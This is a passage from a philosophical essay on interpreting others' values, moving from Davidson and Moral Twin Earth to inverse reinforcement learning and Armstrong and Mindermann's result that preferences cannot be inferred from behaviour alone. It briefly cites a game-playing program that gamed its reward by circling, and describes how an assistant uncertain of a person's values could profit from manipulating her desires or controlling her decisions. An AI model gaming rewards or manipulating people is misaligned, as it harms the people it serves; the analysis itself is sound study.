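Davidson might ask how the interpreter knows that "torvan" expresses admiration. Perhaps the interpreter has noticed that people use the same tone to talk about someone who rescued a drowning child, whom he also admires. If so, interpreting words like "torvan" depends on some agreement elsewhere. But he might also recognise admiration from how people treat those they admire, by imitating them, asking their advice and giving them the best seat. He would not then need to admire any of the same people.

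Davidson says that a creature we could not even in principle understand in terms of our own beliefs and values would have no thoughts at all, rather than strange ones. *On being "Other-minded"* criticises this position and attributes it to "cognitivist and objectivist biases". Even if that diagnosis is wrong, Davidson guarantees agreement among thinkers partly by refusing to count anyone too different from us as a thinker.

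### Everyone right, but about different things

Deep disagreement is often a reason for moral scepticism. If ten communities hold incompatible moral views, and none has special evidence that it is right, each has at best a one in ten chance of being right. Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, adapts this lottery comparison from Sharon Street. Street applies it to evolution, which could have given us quite different moral views, including approval of infanticide.

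If the principle of charity tends to make every community's moral beliefs true, then different communities' beliefs mostly do not contradict each other. Street and Gilbert Harman take moral claims to be true relative to a person's values or moral code, and Dogramaci argues that they rely on charity to reach this view. He finds the view hard to accept. Street has to say, for example, that the Roman emperor Caligula would have no reason to stop torturing people if all his values supported the torture.

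Dogramaci prefers to say that communities have different moral concepts. Suppose an Aztec says it is permissible to cut out the heart of a human sacrifice, and an ancient Egyptian says it is not. Both can be right if the words we translate as "permissible" express different concepts. Caligula still has a reason to stop, because our concept of a reason does not refer to his values.

This saves moral truth from the lottery, but it gives up the convergence that Davidson hoped for and brings back Lillehammer's question about which concept to follow. An Aztec priest who had learned Egyptian could truly say that cutting out the heart was permissible in one sense and impermissible in the other, and he would still have to decide whether to do it. Dogramaci denies, perhaps correctly, that there is a further question about which concept is the right one, since "right" is itself one of our concepts,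 but this would not help the priest decide.

### Could everyone be wrong?

Lewis, as quoted by Lillehammer, found a Davidsonian account of how minds and values are related "intelligible and interesting, but too good to be true". It would be remarkable if we could learn from the nature of interpretation that no community has ever been mostly wrong about what matters.

Error theorists such as Mackie believe that everyone is wrong about morality. Daly and Liggins, in *In Defence of Error Theory*, define an error theory about a subject, roughly, as the view that none of the sentences people use about it is true. Kalf, who defends an error theory about morality, traces the error to a commitment to "robust categorical moral normativity", roughly the view that moral requirements bind people whatever they want.

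Charity does not exclude a moral error theory as easily as it excludes random error. An error theorist attributes to people a single mistake that affects everything they say about right and wrong. An interpreter can still see that the cook applies the word "wrong" to lying and cruelty, and can explain why she thinks these acts break a rule that binds everyone. He also finds that she is right about most other things, including which remarks are lies.

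*The error in the error theory* (2008) offers a more charitable interpretation. It accepts that nothing has absolute authority but denies that moral judgements presuppose such authority. It argues that even if people did assume such authority, the assumption would not be part of what makes moral claims true or false. Harman's discussion of physics, which Dogramaci describes, provides a comparison. Before Einstein, people wrongly assumed that whether two events happened at the same time did not depend on a frame of reference, but it would be harsh to conclude that it had never been true to say that two bells rang at the same time.

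An error theorist can answer that moral talk is more like talk of haunted houses. People who stop believing in ghosts stop calling houses haunted, whereas people who learn about relativity still say that bells ring at the same time. To choose between these comparisons, we would need to know what people would say if they stopped believing in absolute moral authority. *Ethics Without Errors* argues that we cannot in practice do without ethical discourse, which suggests that people would go on calling things wrong. But they might do so because they needed to, not because what they said was true.

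If Lillehammer is right that Davidson has established little convergence on values, a moral error theorist can accept the principle of charity. She can agree that everyone has to value consistency and still deny that anything is morally wrong.

We can also ask whether one community could be massively wrong about values while others were not. Thorpe (2017), in *Radical interpretation, scepticism, and the possibility of shared error*, discusses the objection that an interpreter and a speaker might share massive error about the world. Shared moral error is less far-fetched, since whole societies have approved of slavery. Davidson could reply that slave owners were right about many other things, such as that people should feed their children, return borrowed tools and keep their promises to friends. An owner may have made a hundred sound judgements for every one about slavery. But being right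 in most judgements is a weak standard, because a person can meet it and still be wrong about the most important question.

A community might even be wrong about most things for a time. Dogramaci notes that charity allows for this with ordinary beliefs. If someone removed your brain overnight and connected it to a computer, most of your beliefs about your surroundings would be false in the morning, although your words would eventually refer to your new surroundings. Similarly, suppose a regime teaches children to report their parents to the police and calls this loyalty. At first the children are wrong to call it that, because "loyalty" still means what it meant to their grandparents. But if people keep using the word this way for long enough, charity gives an interpreter increasing reason to translate it differently, so that what they say is true. A dissident who insisted in the first year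 that informing on one's parents is not loyalty would be right, but an interpreter might have to say that someone who insisted on this a century later had misunderstood the word.

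## How can a stranger's word be identified as meaning "wrong" or "ought"?

An interpreter who translates words by what people apply them to will eventually decide that people who call informers loyal mean something else by "loyal". But he could also consider what else they do with the word. If they hold up the people they call loyal as examples to their children, and feel ashamed when nobody calls them loyal, he has some reason to keep the old translation and conclude that they are wrong about who is loyal.

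Hare, in *The language of morals* (1952), recommends something like this second method for the most general value-words. He imagines a missionary who lands on a cannibal island with a grammar book that gives the islanders' word for "good". The missionary uses the word for people who are meek and gentle, which surprises the islanders, who use it for people who are bold and burly and collect plenty of scalps. If the word only described people, the missionary would be misusing it. Hare thinks that the grammar book is right and that the two sides disagree morally, because both use the word to commend people. The islanders can tell that the missionary is commending the meek, but they think the meek don't deserve it.

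Hare distinguishes the descriptive meaning of words like "good", which conveys information about a thing, from their prescriptive meaning, which commends it. If a cook says that a knife is good, we can infer that it is sharp, but only because we know what cooks want from knives. The descriptive meaning varies with the speaker's standards, so an interpreter trying to find a stranger's word for "good" should look for one that people use to commend things. Hare was a non-cognitivist, but realists can use his method too. They then have to explain why words with the same use should refer to the same property when people apply them to such different things.

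### Moral Twin Earth

Some realists hoped to explain what moral words refer to in the way philosophers explain words for natural substances. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the clear, tasteless liquid that people call "water" is XYZ, a compound other than H2O. Most philosophers think that "water" refers to XYZ there, because that is the liquid its people have always dealt with. So a visitor from Earth who says "Water is H2O" does not disagree with a local who says "Water is XYZ". Richard Boyd proposed that "good" similarly refers to whatever property causally regulates people's use of the word, which is roughly the property that shapes over time what they apply it to.

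Horgan and Timmons (1992), in *Troubles on moral twin earth*, turned Putnam's story against this kind of realism. Their argument, which *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* also sets out, goes roughly as follows:

1. On Earth, suppose, a consequentialist property regulates the use of "good". People apply the word to acts that maximise happiness, and resent those who act otherwise.
2. On Moral Twin Earth, a different property regulates it. People apply "good" to acts that they could will as a universal law, and resent those who do anything else.
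3. The word plays the same part in people's decisions and feelings on both planets.
4. If causal regulation fixes what a word refers to, "good" refers to different properties on the two planets.
5. Suppose someone from Earth says that it would be good to kill one innocent person to save several others, and someone from Moral Twin Earth denies it. Both could then be right, and they would not really be disagreeing.
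6. But they clearly seem to be disagreeing.
7. So causal regulation does not fix what "good" refers to.

The argument is also a problem for Davidson's view that we learn what "Good!" means in the same way we learn what "Rain!" means. An interpreter who went by what prompted the word would translate it differently on the two planets. Myers could say that people on one of the planets are responding badly to the same reasons, but he would have to base this on something other than what causes their judgements.

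Several philosophers have questioned the sixth step. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses critics who advise realists to accept that the two communities only seem to disagree. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) argues that the example leaves out too much detail and becomes less convincing when we add it. We might wonder, for instance, why people with the same needs and feelings as ours would still favour a different property after centuries of argument. If their needs and feelings differ from ours, it is less obvious that their word means "good".

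Muñoz, in *Moral Language and Moral Discovery*, discusses Janice Dowell's objection that our impressions of what words mean on an imaginary planet are poor evidence, because none of us is a competent speaker of its language. Her warning about intuitions is fair, but interpreters are never competent speakers at first, and they still have to decide how to translate. Horgan and Timmons defend the intuitions against another critic in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. Elliott and Isserow, in *Moral Kombat*, argue that disagreement between communities creates no special difficulty for analytic naturalists, who think we can analyse moral concepts in naturalistic terms.

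### The concept that governs blame

Robert Williams, in *Normative Reference Magnets* (2018), accepts that the two communities disagree and tries to explain how they can. (He later developed his theory of interpretation in a book, *The Metaphysics of Representation*.) He concentrates on the concept of moral wrongness and its connection with blame. Suppose someone has a concept W that works like this:

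- When she judges that an act was W, this makes her blame the person who did it, unless she thinks that person had an excuse.
- When she judges that an act was not W, this prevents her from blaming anyone for it.

Williams claims W then refers to wrongness, whatever acts she applies it to. For concreteness, he assumes that an act is wrong if it violates Kant's categorical imperative, which, roughly, forbids people to act on principles they could not will everyone to follow. He says nothing depends on this choice, and invites utilitarians to substitute their own account.

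An interpreter might recognise a word for "wrong" in a language he is still learning. Suppose a neighbour's goats eat a cook's beans. She says "Drev!" and refuses to speak to the neighbour, but relents when she hears that a storm broke his fence. If she had only been upset about losing the beans, this news would have made no difference, since they are still gone. The interpreter therefore has some evidence that she was blaming her neighbour and that "drev" is her word for what he did. The interpreter would still have to distinguish moral blame from similar reactions. Williams assumes that blame in the strict sense goes only with moral wrongness, and that someone who "blames herself" for an unwise but harmless purchase is speaking loosely.

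Williams's explanation develops Lewis's requirement that an interpreter attribute reasonable desires. On his version, the correct interpretation of a person makes her as responsive as possible to good reasons for her beliefs, feelings and actions. His example is Sally, who judges that Harry's cheating in his exams was W and blames him for it. She also judges that his tactical voting was not W, and does not blame him for that. The argument has four premises:

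1. The correct interpretation of Sally is the one on which she is most responsive to reasons overall.
2. That interpretation also makes the best sense of the link between her judgements about W and blame.
3. If a reason-responsive person judges that Harry's cheating was wrong and unexcused, this directly makes her blame him. Judging that it had some other feature would not directly make her blame him, unless every act with that feature is wrong.
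4. If such a person judges that his voting was not wrong, this directly stops her blaming him. Judging that it lacked some other feature would not directly stop her, unless every wrong act has that feature.

The last two premises rule out every referent for W except wrongness. Here are four candidates, assuming Kant was right about what is wrong.

| Candidate | Is it reasonable to blame someone directly for an act that has this feature? | Is it reasonable to withhold blame directly because an act lacks it? |
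|---|---|---|
| Failing to maximise happiness | No | No |
| Deceiving others for one's own benefit | Yes | No |
| Being wrong or rude | No | Yes |
| Being wrong | Yes | Yes |

Deception is too narrow, because Harry might have been cruel without deceiving anyone. "Wrong or rude" is too broad, because he might only have been rude.

Sally may be a convinced utilitarian who thinks that acts are W exactly when they fail to maximise happiness. She will often blame people after noticing that they have failed to maximise it. But she infers from this failure that they acted wrongly, and that inference is the direct cause of her blame. So W still refers to wrongness, and Sally is mistaken about which acts are wrong.

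Premises 3 and 4 are claims about whom it is reasonable to blame, and Williams acknowledges that they belong to ethics. They assume that there is a property of wrongness, which error theorists deny. They also assume that everyone has reason to respond to it, whatever their aims. Boyd and Peter Railton hold that moral reasons depend on aims, though these may be deeply rooted in human nature. If they are right, Williams can conclude only that W refers to wrongness for people who share those aims.

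Williams therefore reasons in the opposite direction to Davidson, who argues from interpretation to correct values. Williams starts from truths about reasons and works out what people's concepts refer to, so he offers no help to someone who doubts that there are such truths. He also does not conclude that people are largely right about what is wrong. Everyone on one of the two planets could misapply W for centuries and still be thinking about wrongness. Allowing for such widespread error is an advantage if whole societies have been mistaken about slavery. A similar account of "just" would explain how Lillehammer's villagers can disagree about justice when they do not share the criteria for it.

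### People who are unreasonable either way

The second premise is not true of everyone. Williams imagines Suzy, who blames people for acts she judges to be W, but who also infers "That was W" directly from "That did not maximise happiness", and would do so whatever anyone said. If W refers to wrongness, she has no good reason for this inference. If it refers to failing to maximise happiness, the inference is fine but she has no good reason to blame people for W acts. Williams concludes that her concept does not determinately refer to wrongness. He thinks this is the right verdict on Suzy anyway, and restricts his claim to exclude people like her.

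Sally is different because she arrived at utilitarianism by considering cases and arguing with friends and family. Her view is reasonable, even if it is false, as the Kantian assumption implies. If we took her to be thinking about happiness whenever she used W, more of her beliefs would be true, but her blame would no longer make sense. Williams prefers the interpretation on which she is reasonable but mistaken, much as Grandy did in the case of Paul and the martini.

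Sally and Suzy might be hard to tell apart. A child who grows up among utilitarians may learn the word "wrong" together with the rule about happiness, and never hear anyone question it. An interpreter might have to argue with her about a difficult case and see whether she wavers. Williams also reports a journal referee's worry that our sense of disagreement between the two planets may not depend on how firmly people there connect wrongness with happiness.

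He also considers Sarpek, a Klingon (a member of a warrior species in *Star Trek*) whose moral code values personal honour and condemns mercy. Sarpek judges that Theresa's kindness was W, and blames her for it. If his upbringing makes both the judgement and the blame reasonable, W refers to wrongness for him, as it does for Sally. If it makes neither reasonable, he may be more like Suzy, because some other interpretation might at least improve his beliefs. It may also be reasonable for him to believe that Theresa acted wrongly but not to blame her. Williams thinks W would still refer to wrongness then, since no other interpretation seems likely to make Sarpek more reasonable.

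Williams does not decide which description is correct. So two anthropologists might agree about everything Sarpek says and does but still translate him differently, because they disagree about whether a bad upbringing can justify a cruel belief.

### Are some properties easier to refer to?

In 2016 Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson proposed another explanation of how the two planets can disagree, based on a different idea of Lewis's. Many ways of assigning properties to people's words would make most of what they say true. Lewis suggested choosing among them partly by favouring "natural" properties, which mark real similarities between things. Green is more natural than "grue", for example, which applies to things that are green and first observed before a certain date, or blue and first observed after it. Philosophers call natural properties "reference magnets", because a word can refer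 to one even if a less natural property would fit its use slightly better.

Lewis seems to have measured a property's naturalness by how easily we can define it in terms of fundamental physics, and by that measure wrongness would not be very natural. Dunaway and McPherson count the basic properties of any serious science as perfectly natural, and they include moral theory among the sciences. On their view, if Kant was right, "wrong" would refer to violating the categorical imperative even on a planet of utilitarians. This interpretation makes fewer of the utilitarians' beliefs true, but Dunaway and McPherson think the gain in naturalness outweighs that loss.

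Williams objects that other properties could be just as natural as wrongness. Suppose people on a third planet are egoists, who think it wrong to do anything except what is best for oneself. Maximising self-interest may be a basic property in economics or psychology. If so, failing to maximise self-interest will be as natural a candidate for the meaning of their word "wrong" as wrongness is, and will fit more of what they say. Their word would therefore refer to that property, and they would not be disagreeing with us about what is wrong, even though they use their word to guide blame just as we use ours. Williams argues that a theory based on naturalness faces this problem whenever people mistake some other highly natural property for wrongness.

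He gives naturalness a smaller role. Suppose someone systematically looks for emeralds, finds five hundred, sees that they are all green, and concludes that all emeralds are like this. We could take her word for their colour to mean "green" or "grue", since every emerald she has seen is both. But if her evidence gives her reason to believe that all emeralds are green and none to believe that they are all grue, interpreting her word as "green" makes her more reasonable. This gives us a reason to prefer natural properties only when interpreting words that people use in such generalisations. Similarly, wrongness is a magnet only for concepts that play the right part in blame or decisions.

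### Which "ought" to follow

Even if a word's role determines what it refers to, some philosophers doubt that this gives realists all they want. In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Matti Eklund considers a community with a word that guides action as "ought" does for us but applies to different acts. Each community could truly say that it was doing what it "ought" to do. If we asked whose concept was better, the other community might have its own rival to "better" as well. Eklund thinks that "ardent realists", who have the most ambitious view of normative facts, must rule out such communities by holding that a concept's role fixes what it applies to. McPherson's *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity* (2018) replies that this would do nothing to secure ardent realism. One reason it might not help is that the property that interests the other community would still exist, and we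 could introduce a word for it.

In a recent exchange about the philosopher Timothy Williamson's work, Street raised a similar difficulty. If two communities' different attitudes make "good" refer to different properties, Street complained, neither can accuse the other of a mistake. Williamson (2021), in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism*, answers that both communities may still be stating truths that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. If we had used the numeral "2" to mean three, the sentence "E = mc²" would have been false, but this does not make physics depend on us. He accepts that the two communities are not disagreeing, just as people on Earth and Twin Earth do not disagree about water.

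Williamson thinks that many of our evaluations are local in this way. A leopard chasing an impala takes it to be good that she catches the impala, and the impala takes this to be bad. Both are right, since each is concerned with its own needs. He allows that people may aspire to non-local moral judgements, and compares this to how physicists arrived at universal laws. But realism about value, as Street defines it, does not require them to succeed.

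Williamson's defence of realism also appears in *Good as usual* (2025). In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) grants that this kind of realism is true but argues that it cannot settle what to do. Suppose a visitor to Moral Twin Earth knows everything about both communities' standards. She knows that she ought to kill one person to save five. She also knows that she "ought-twin" not to, where "ought-twin" stands for the other community's standard, and she can't act on both pieces of knowledge.

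Telling her that she ought to do what she ought to do would not help, because she also ought-twin to do what she ought-twin to do. Learning which standard is more natural would not help either. Clarke-Doane borrows an example from Eklund in which two communities use "tasty" for different foods. One community likes foods that contain a particular chemical element, so its word picks out a more natural property, but this does not show that the community has better taste.

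A realist might reply that once the visitor knows what she ought to do, that settles the question. Clarke-Doane asks what "settles" means. If it stands for a factual relation between her knowledge and her decision, there is also a relation of "settling-twin", and she can ask which of them matters. If it expresses a commitment to act, her commitment closes the question, not her knowledge. He concludes that only non-cognitivists avoid the problem, because for them deciding what she ought to do is deciding what to do. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* had proposed a compromise, on which realists are right about moral judgements but the last "ought" before an action expresses an attitude. People on the two planets would then conflict over what to do, even if their moral words referred to different properties.

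A similar difficulty arises for Williams. A philosopher on Moral Twin Earth could hold that the correct interpretation makes people most responsive to "reasons-twin", and conclude that W refers to wrongness-twin. Williams would have to insist that what people think depends on reasons and not on reasons-twin. He could add that when the visitor asks which standard to follow, she is using a concept that guides her decisions, so on his theory she is asking what she ought to do, and her question has an answer. Clarke-Doane would say that even an omniscient expert on meaning could not resolve her dilemma. He seems right that she would still have to decide after learning all the facts about words. But she would still have to decide after learning any other fact too, so this may not be a special weakness of facts about what she ought to do.

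Clarke-Doane also suggests that people may not need normative knowledge to decide what to do. Someone deciding whether to save a drowning child needs to know that the child is drowning and within reach, but need not know that it would be good to help. If people usually decide this way, an interpreter will learn little about their word for "ought" by watching rescues. The interpreter may learn more by listening to what they say afterwards to a bystander who did nothing.

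## Can an algorithm learn values from imperfect behaviour?

An interpreter can ask a bystander why he did nothing, but a program that has to learn what people want often has only records of what they did. Engineers would like programs to learn this because it is hard to write down what a machine should aim at. In reinforcement learning, engineers give a machine a reward function, which assigns numbers to states or actions, and the machine learns to collect as much reward as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, in which a program got a high score by going in circles and never finished the course.

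Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), hoped it would help machines learn skills from experts and help scientists find out what animals want. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), engineers have since used it to guide self-driving vehicles in unfamiliar surroundings.

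When a reward function inferred from human driving is used to train a car, it may not matter whether the function describes what the drivers really wanted, as long as the car drives well. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this use from trying to understand a person's preferences, which takes more than reproducing her behaviour. Anyone trying to understand her preferences this way faces the radical interpreter's problem, with a reward function in place of desires.

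### If we know how the agent chooses

In the easiest case, an observer knows everything about the agent except her reward function. He knows which states she can be in, what she can do in each, and how likely each action is to lead to each new state. He knows her discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for each step of delay. He also knows her policy, which is what she would do in each state, and that no other policy would bring her more reward on average.

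Even this observer can't work out what she wants. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that if the reward is zero everywhere, all policies are equally good, so hers is optimal whatever she does. Her policy is also optimal if she gets a positive reward for whatever she does and nothing for anything else. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function on which her policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes a reward of zero, but nothing she does shows that she would lose much by acting differently. If a cook always uses sage because she likes it slightly more than thyme, this method would make her seem to care a great deal about sage.

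Other rival reward functions are harder to dismiss. Suppose the cook grows sage in her garden and has a discount factor of 0.9. Here are two possible reward functions for the steps she might take.

| Step | Reward (first account) | Reward (second account) |
|---|---|---|
| She goes from the kitchen to the garden | 0 | 4.5 |
| She picks sage and puts it in the stew | 10 | 5 |
| She goes back to the kitchen with nothing | 0 | −5 |

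On the first account she cares only about getting sage into the stew. On the second she cares less about the stew, enjoys going out to the garden, and hates coming back empty-handed. Fetching the sage is worth 9 on both accounts (0 + 0.9 × 10 on the first, 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 on the second). Walking to the garden and back for nothing is worth 0 on both (4.5 − 0.9 × 5 on the second). So she should do the same thing on either account.

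We can produce such rivals by giving every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the example, the garden has a potential of 5 and everything else has a potential of 0. Whatever the cook gains by entering a state, she loses when she leaves it, so her total changes only by an amount that depends on where she started. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng and colleagues proved that this method, called reward shaping, never changes which policies are best. They also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the best policies in every environment.

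Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to know. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a test. Let f(R) be the evidence that a reward function R would produce, and let g(R) be what the observer wants to work out. The evidence is sufficient if, for any two reward functions R₁ and R₂,

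f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

An engineer who only wants a robot that fetches sage when the cook would can build the same robot using either account, but the two accounts differ on whether the cook enjoys her garden.

Skalse and colleagues also describe an ambiguity in how reward is divided among an action's possible results. The cook's policy depends only on the average reward she can expect from each action, so we can move reward from one possible result to another as long as the average stays the same. The second spiteful account of her dinner party, which gave her sensible beliefs, relied on this ambiguity.

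### Watching the agent in different circumstances

An agent who sometimes chooses less than the best option reveals more than a perfect one, because how often she chooses each option indicates how much she prefers it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), study agents of this kind. They prove that the observer still has a great deal of freedom. He can assign any value v(s) he likes to each state, and exactly one reward function will then fit her behaviour:

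r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′).

Here π(a|s) is how often she takes action a in state s, T(s′|s, a) is the probability that this leads to state s′, and the sum is over all the states the action might lead to. The number λ measures how noisy her choices are.

We can see roughly why by counting. If there are five states with three possible actions in each, the observer has 15 rewards to find. The frequencies of the three actions in each state must add up to 1, so he gets only two independent numbers per state, or ten in all, and has to choose the other five himself.

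Cao and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that immediate rewards are hard to separate from later ones. The cook may go to the garden because she likes being there or because of what she can do next. An observer can learn more if he also sees what she does when later rewards matter less to her. Suppose she is in a hurry and her discount factor falls to 0.5. Fetching the sage is now worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 on the first account and 4.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7 on the second. If she sometimes stays in the kitchen instead, she will do so less often if the second account is correct.

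Cao and colleagues prove that observing an agent under two different discount factors, or in two environments where the same actions have sufficiently different results, can determine its reward function up to a constant. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that observing an agent in sufficiently varied environments makes it possible to predict its behaviour in a new one, even when the observations do not fully determine the reward function.

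These results are encouraging, but they depend on a lot of prior knowledge. The observer has to know how noisy the agent's choices are and how much she discounts the future. He also has to know that she wants the same things on both occasions, and a cook in a hurry may want a different dinner.

### If we do not know how the agent chooses

Suppose somebody offers the cook tea or coffee every day, and she chooses tea 73% of the time. Many algorithms assume that people choose an option with a probability proportional to exp(βu), where u is the option's utility and β indicates how reliably they choose what they prefer. The ratio of her choices is then

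0.73 / 0.27 ≈ 2.7 ≈ exp(β(u(tea) − u(coffee))).

Since exp(1) is also about 2.7, β times the difference in utility must be about 1. We cannot infer β itself from her choices.

| β | Advantage of tea over coffee | What she prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Tea |
| 2 | 0.5 | Tea |
| −1 | −1 | Coffee |

The difference between the first two rows does little harm, because both put tea first. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that someone who uses this choice rule with the wrong β can still rank policies correctly, but only if β is positive. In the last row, the cook likes coffee better and tends to choose what she likes less. If we watched her for another year, we would measure the 73% more precisely without learning whether β is 1 or −1.

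A negative β is an absurd account of how people choose drinks, but in some situations people reliably do the opposite of what they want. A nervous man may say the wrong thing whenever he talks to a woman he hopes to impress. An observer who assumed β was always positive would conclude that he wanted to put her off.

Armstrong and Mindermann study the problem in a more general form. They use the word "planner" for any rule, however irrational, that turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function is compatible with the agent's behaviour when p(R) = π, where π is her policy. They assume that the observer knows her environment and exactly what she would do in every possible state, so that the problem cannot be due to a shortage of data.

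Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. So if we put no limits on how badly someone can plan, she might want anything. This is a "no free lunch" theorem, meaning one that shows no method can succeed without some assumption about the problem. Seeing the agent in more environments helped when we knew how she chose, but it may not help here, because she can make mistakes in the new environments too.

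Three compatible pairs are especially important to their argument.

| Description of the agent | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
| Fully anti-rational | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
| Indifferent | Does the same thing whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything |

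Suppose the cook picks up a hot pan and burns her hand. If she is fully rational, she did what she wanted to do. If she is fully anti-rational, she did what she most wanted to avoid, as she always does. If she is indifferent, she doesn't care about her hand or anything else. All three descriptions predict her behaviour perfectly.

We can also reverse any sensible account of her. For any planner p, we can define an opposite planner −p that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so −p(R) = p(−R). The pair (−p, −R) then fits her behaviour as well as (p, R) does, because −p(−R) = p(R) = π. This reversal turns an account of a kind cook who occasionally forgets the salt into an account of a cruel cook whose attempts at cruelty nearly always turn out to be kind. Unlike the spiteful accounts of her dinner party, the reversed account changes how her desires lead to action.

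### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

Scientists often face rival theories that fit all the evidence, and they usually choose the simplest. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post that follows up the paper, gives the example of a theory on which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could count against this theory without also counting against general relativity. We reject it because the angels are an unnecessary complication, but accepting it wouldn't change our predictions. No evidence will ever change the relative probability of rival accounts of the cook's preferences either, but a machine that tried to give her what she wants would act quite differently depending on which account it used.

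Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity does not favour the account we would want the machine to use. They measure how complex something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, which is called its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If we have a program for a compatible pair, we can get the agent's policy just by applying the planner to the reward function. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy.
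2. If we have a program for her policy, we can produce each of the three odd pairs with a little extra code. For example, the reward function that makes her fully rational is "1 if this is what she would do, otherwise 0".
3. So the three odd pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be.
4. A reasonable account of her contains information that is not in her policy, such as which of her actions are mistakes and how serious they are.
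5. So a reasonable account is more complex than the odd ones.

The fourth step is the least certain, and they present the conclusion they draw from it as a conjecture. They support it with psychological research. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of these people would have to include the size of the effect for each person and each product. People also disagree about what counts as irrational. Psychologists have found systematic differences between how Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour, and even the order of the questions can change what someone says about her own values. If two observers who know exactly what the cook would do can reasonably disagree about her mistakes, her policy alone is not enough to identify those mistakes.

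The argument also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the digit 0 stands for the reasonable account and every rival needs an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by assuming that the few operations they use, such as reversing a planner, have short programs. They admit that nobody has settled which languages are reasonable. They also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time does not exclude the odd pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude these three, but we could get around this requirement by using one odd description for half the situations the agent might face and another for the rest.

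Simplicity may give slightly more reason to reject the account that reverses all the cook's desires, which uses the same planner and reward function as the sensible account with two minus signs added. One common way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's probability for each extra binary digit in its program. If the minus signs took up ten digits, the reversed account would be about a thousand times less likely than the sensible one. But most languages can express "choose the lowest" as briefly as "choose the highest", so the difference could easily be smaller. It would also be odd for our best reason for thinking the cook is kind to depend on how programming languages write minus signs.

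### How much could a wrong guess cost?

Regret is a measure of how much someone loses because a machine guesses wrongly about what she wants. If V\*(R) is the most value that any policy could achieve for reward function R, and V(π, R) is what policy π achieves, then

regret(π, R) = V\*(R) − V(π, R).

Suppose a robot has to serve the cook either tea or coffee, and each is worth something between −1 and 1 to her. If it serves tea and she values tea at −1 and coffee at 1, the regret is 2, the highest possible. If it tosses a coin instead, the regret is only 1, because on average she gets 0 when she could have had 1. The regret is also 1 if she has the opposite preference, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret.

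Armstrong and Mindermann take the general result from a 2017 paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues about machines that receive corrupted reward signals. For any policy, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half the highest possible regret. This is because whatever a policy gains on a reward function R, it loses on the negative of R, so its regrets on the two functions add up to the difference between the best and worst possible results on R. At least one of the regrets must therefore be at least half that difference.

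This result concerns the worst case, so it should alarm us only if we take the worst case seriously. A robot that assumes people dislike burns could go badly wrong in a world where people like them, but we have no reason to think we live in that world. The theorem shows that our confidence that people dislike burns has to come from something other than their behaviour.

A machine that gives even a small probability to a strange account of someone's values may also have a reason to manipulate them. Suppose an assistant can leave the cook as she is, which is worth 10 to her, or persuade her to want nothing but cheap biscuits. It assigns a 1% probability to her new desire being what she really wants, in which case the biscuits would be worth 2,000. Persuading her then has an expected value of at least 0.01 × 2,000 = 20, which is more than 10, even if it is worth nothing to her otherwise. Armstrong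 and Mindermann call this overriding the human reward function. They add that if she is not already fully rational, a machine could always do better by her supposed reward function by taking control of her decisions.

### What the reviewers doubted

NIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, published three reviews of it. One reviewer praised it highly. Another objected that it made strong claims about human behaviour without experiments on humans, and that existing algorithms often work well even though everyone knows the reward is ambiguous. The second objection is fair for algorithms that imitate experts at well-defined tasks. It does not affect the first theorem, which is about what anyone could infer from behaviour, so no experiment on behaviour could refute the theorem.

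The third reviewer thought the result about regret was not really new, because Everitt and colleagues had already proved it. This reviewer also doubted the argument about simplicity. The version submitted to the conference assumed that a reasonable account was more complex than the policy by more than a certain amount, and the reviewer objected that this amount could be very large. After reading the reply to the review, the reviewer accepted that reasonable accounts probably are that much more complex, and raised the paper's score. But nobody has measured how much more complex they are.

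Even if the conjecture is wrong and a reasonable account is about as simple as the odd ones, simplicity gives us no reason to prefer the reasonable account. It would have to be clearly simpler, and the first three steps of the argument make this very unlikely.

### Building human mistakes into the algorithm

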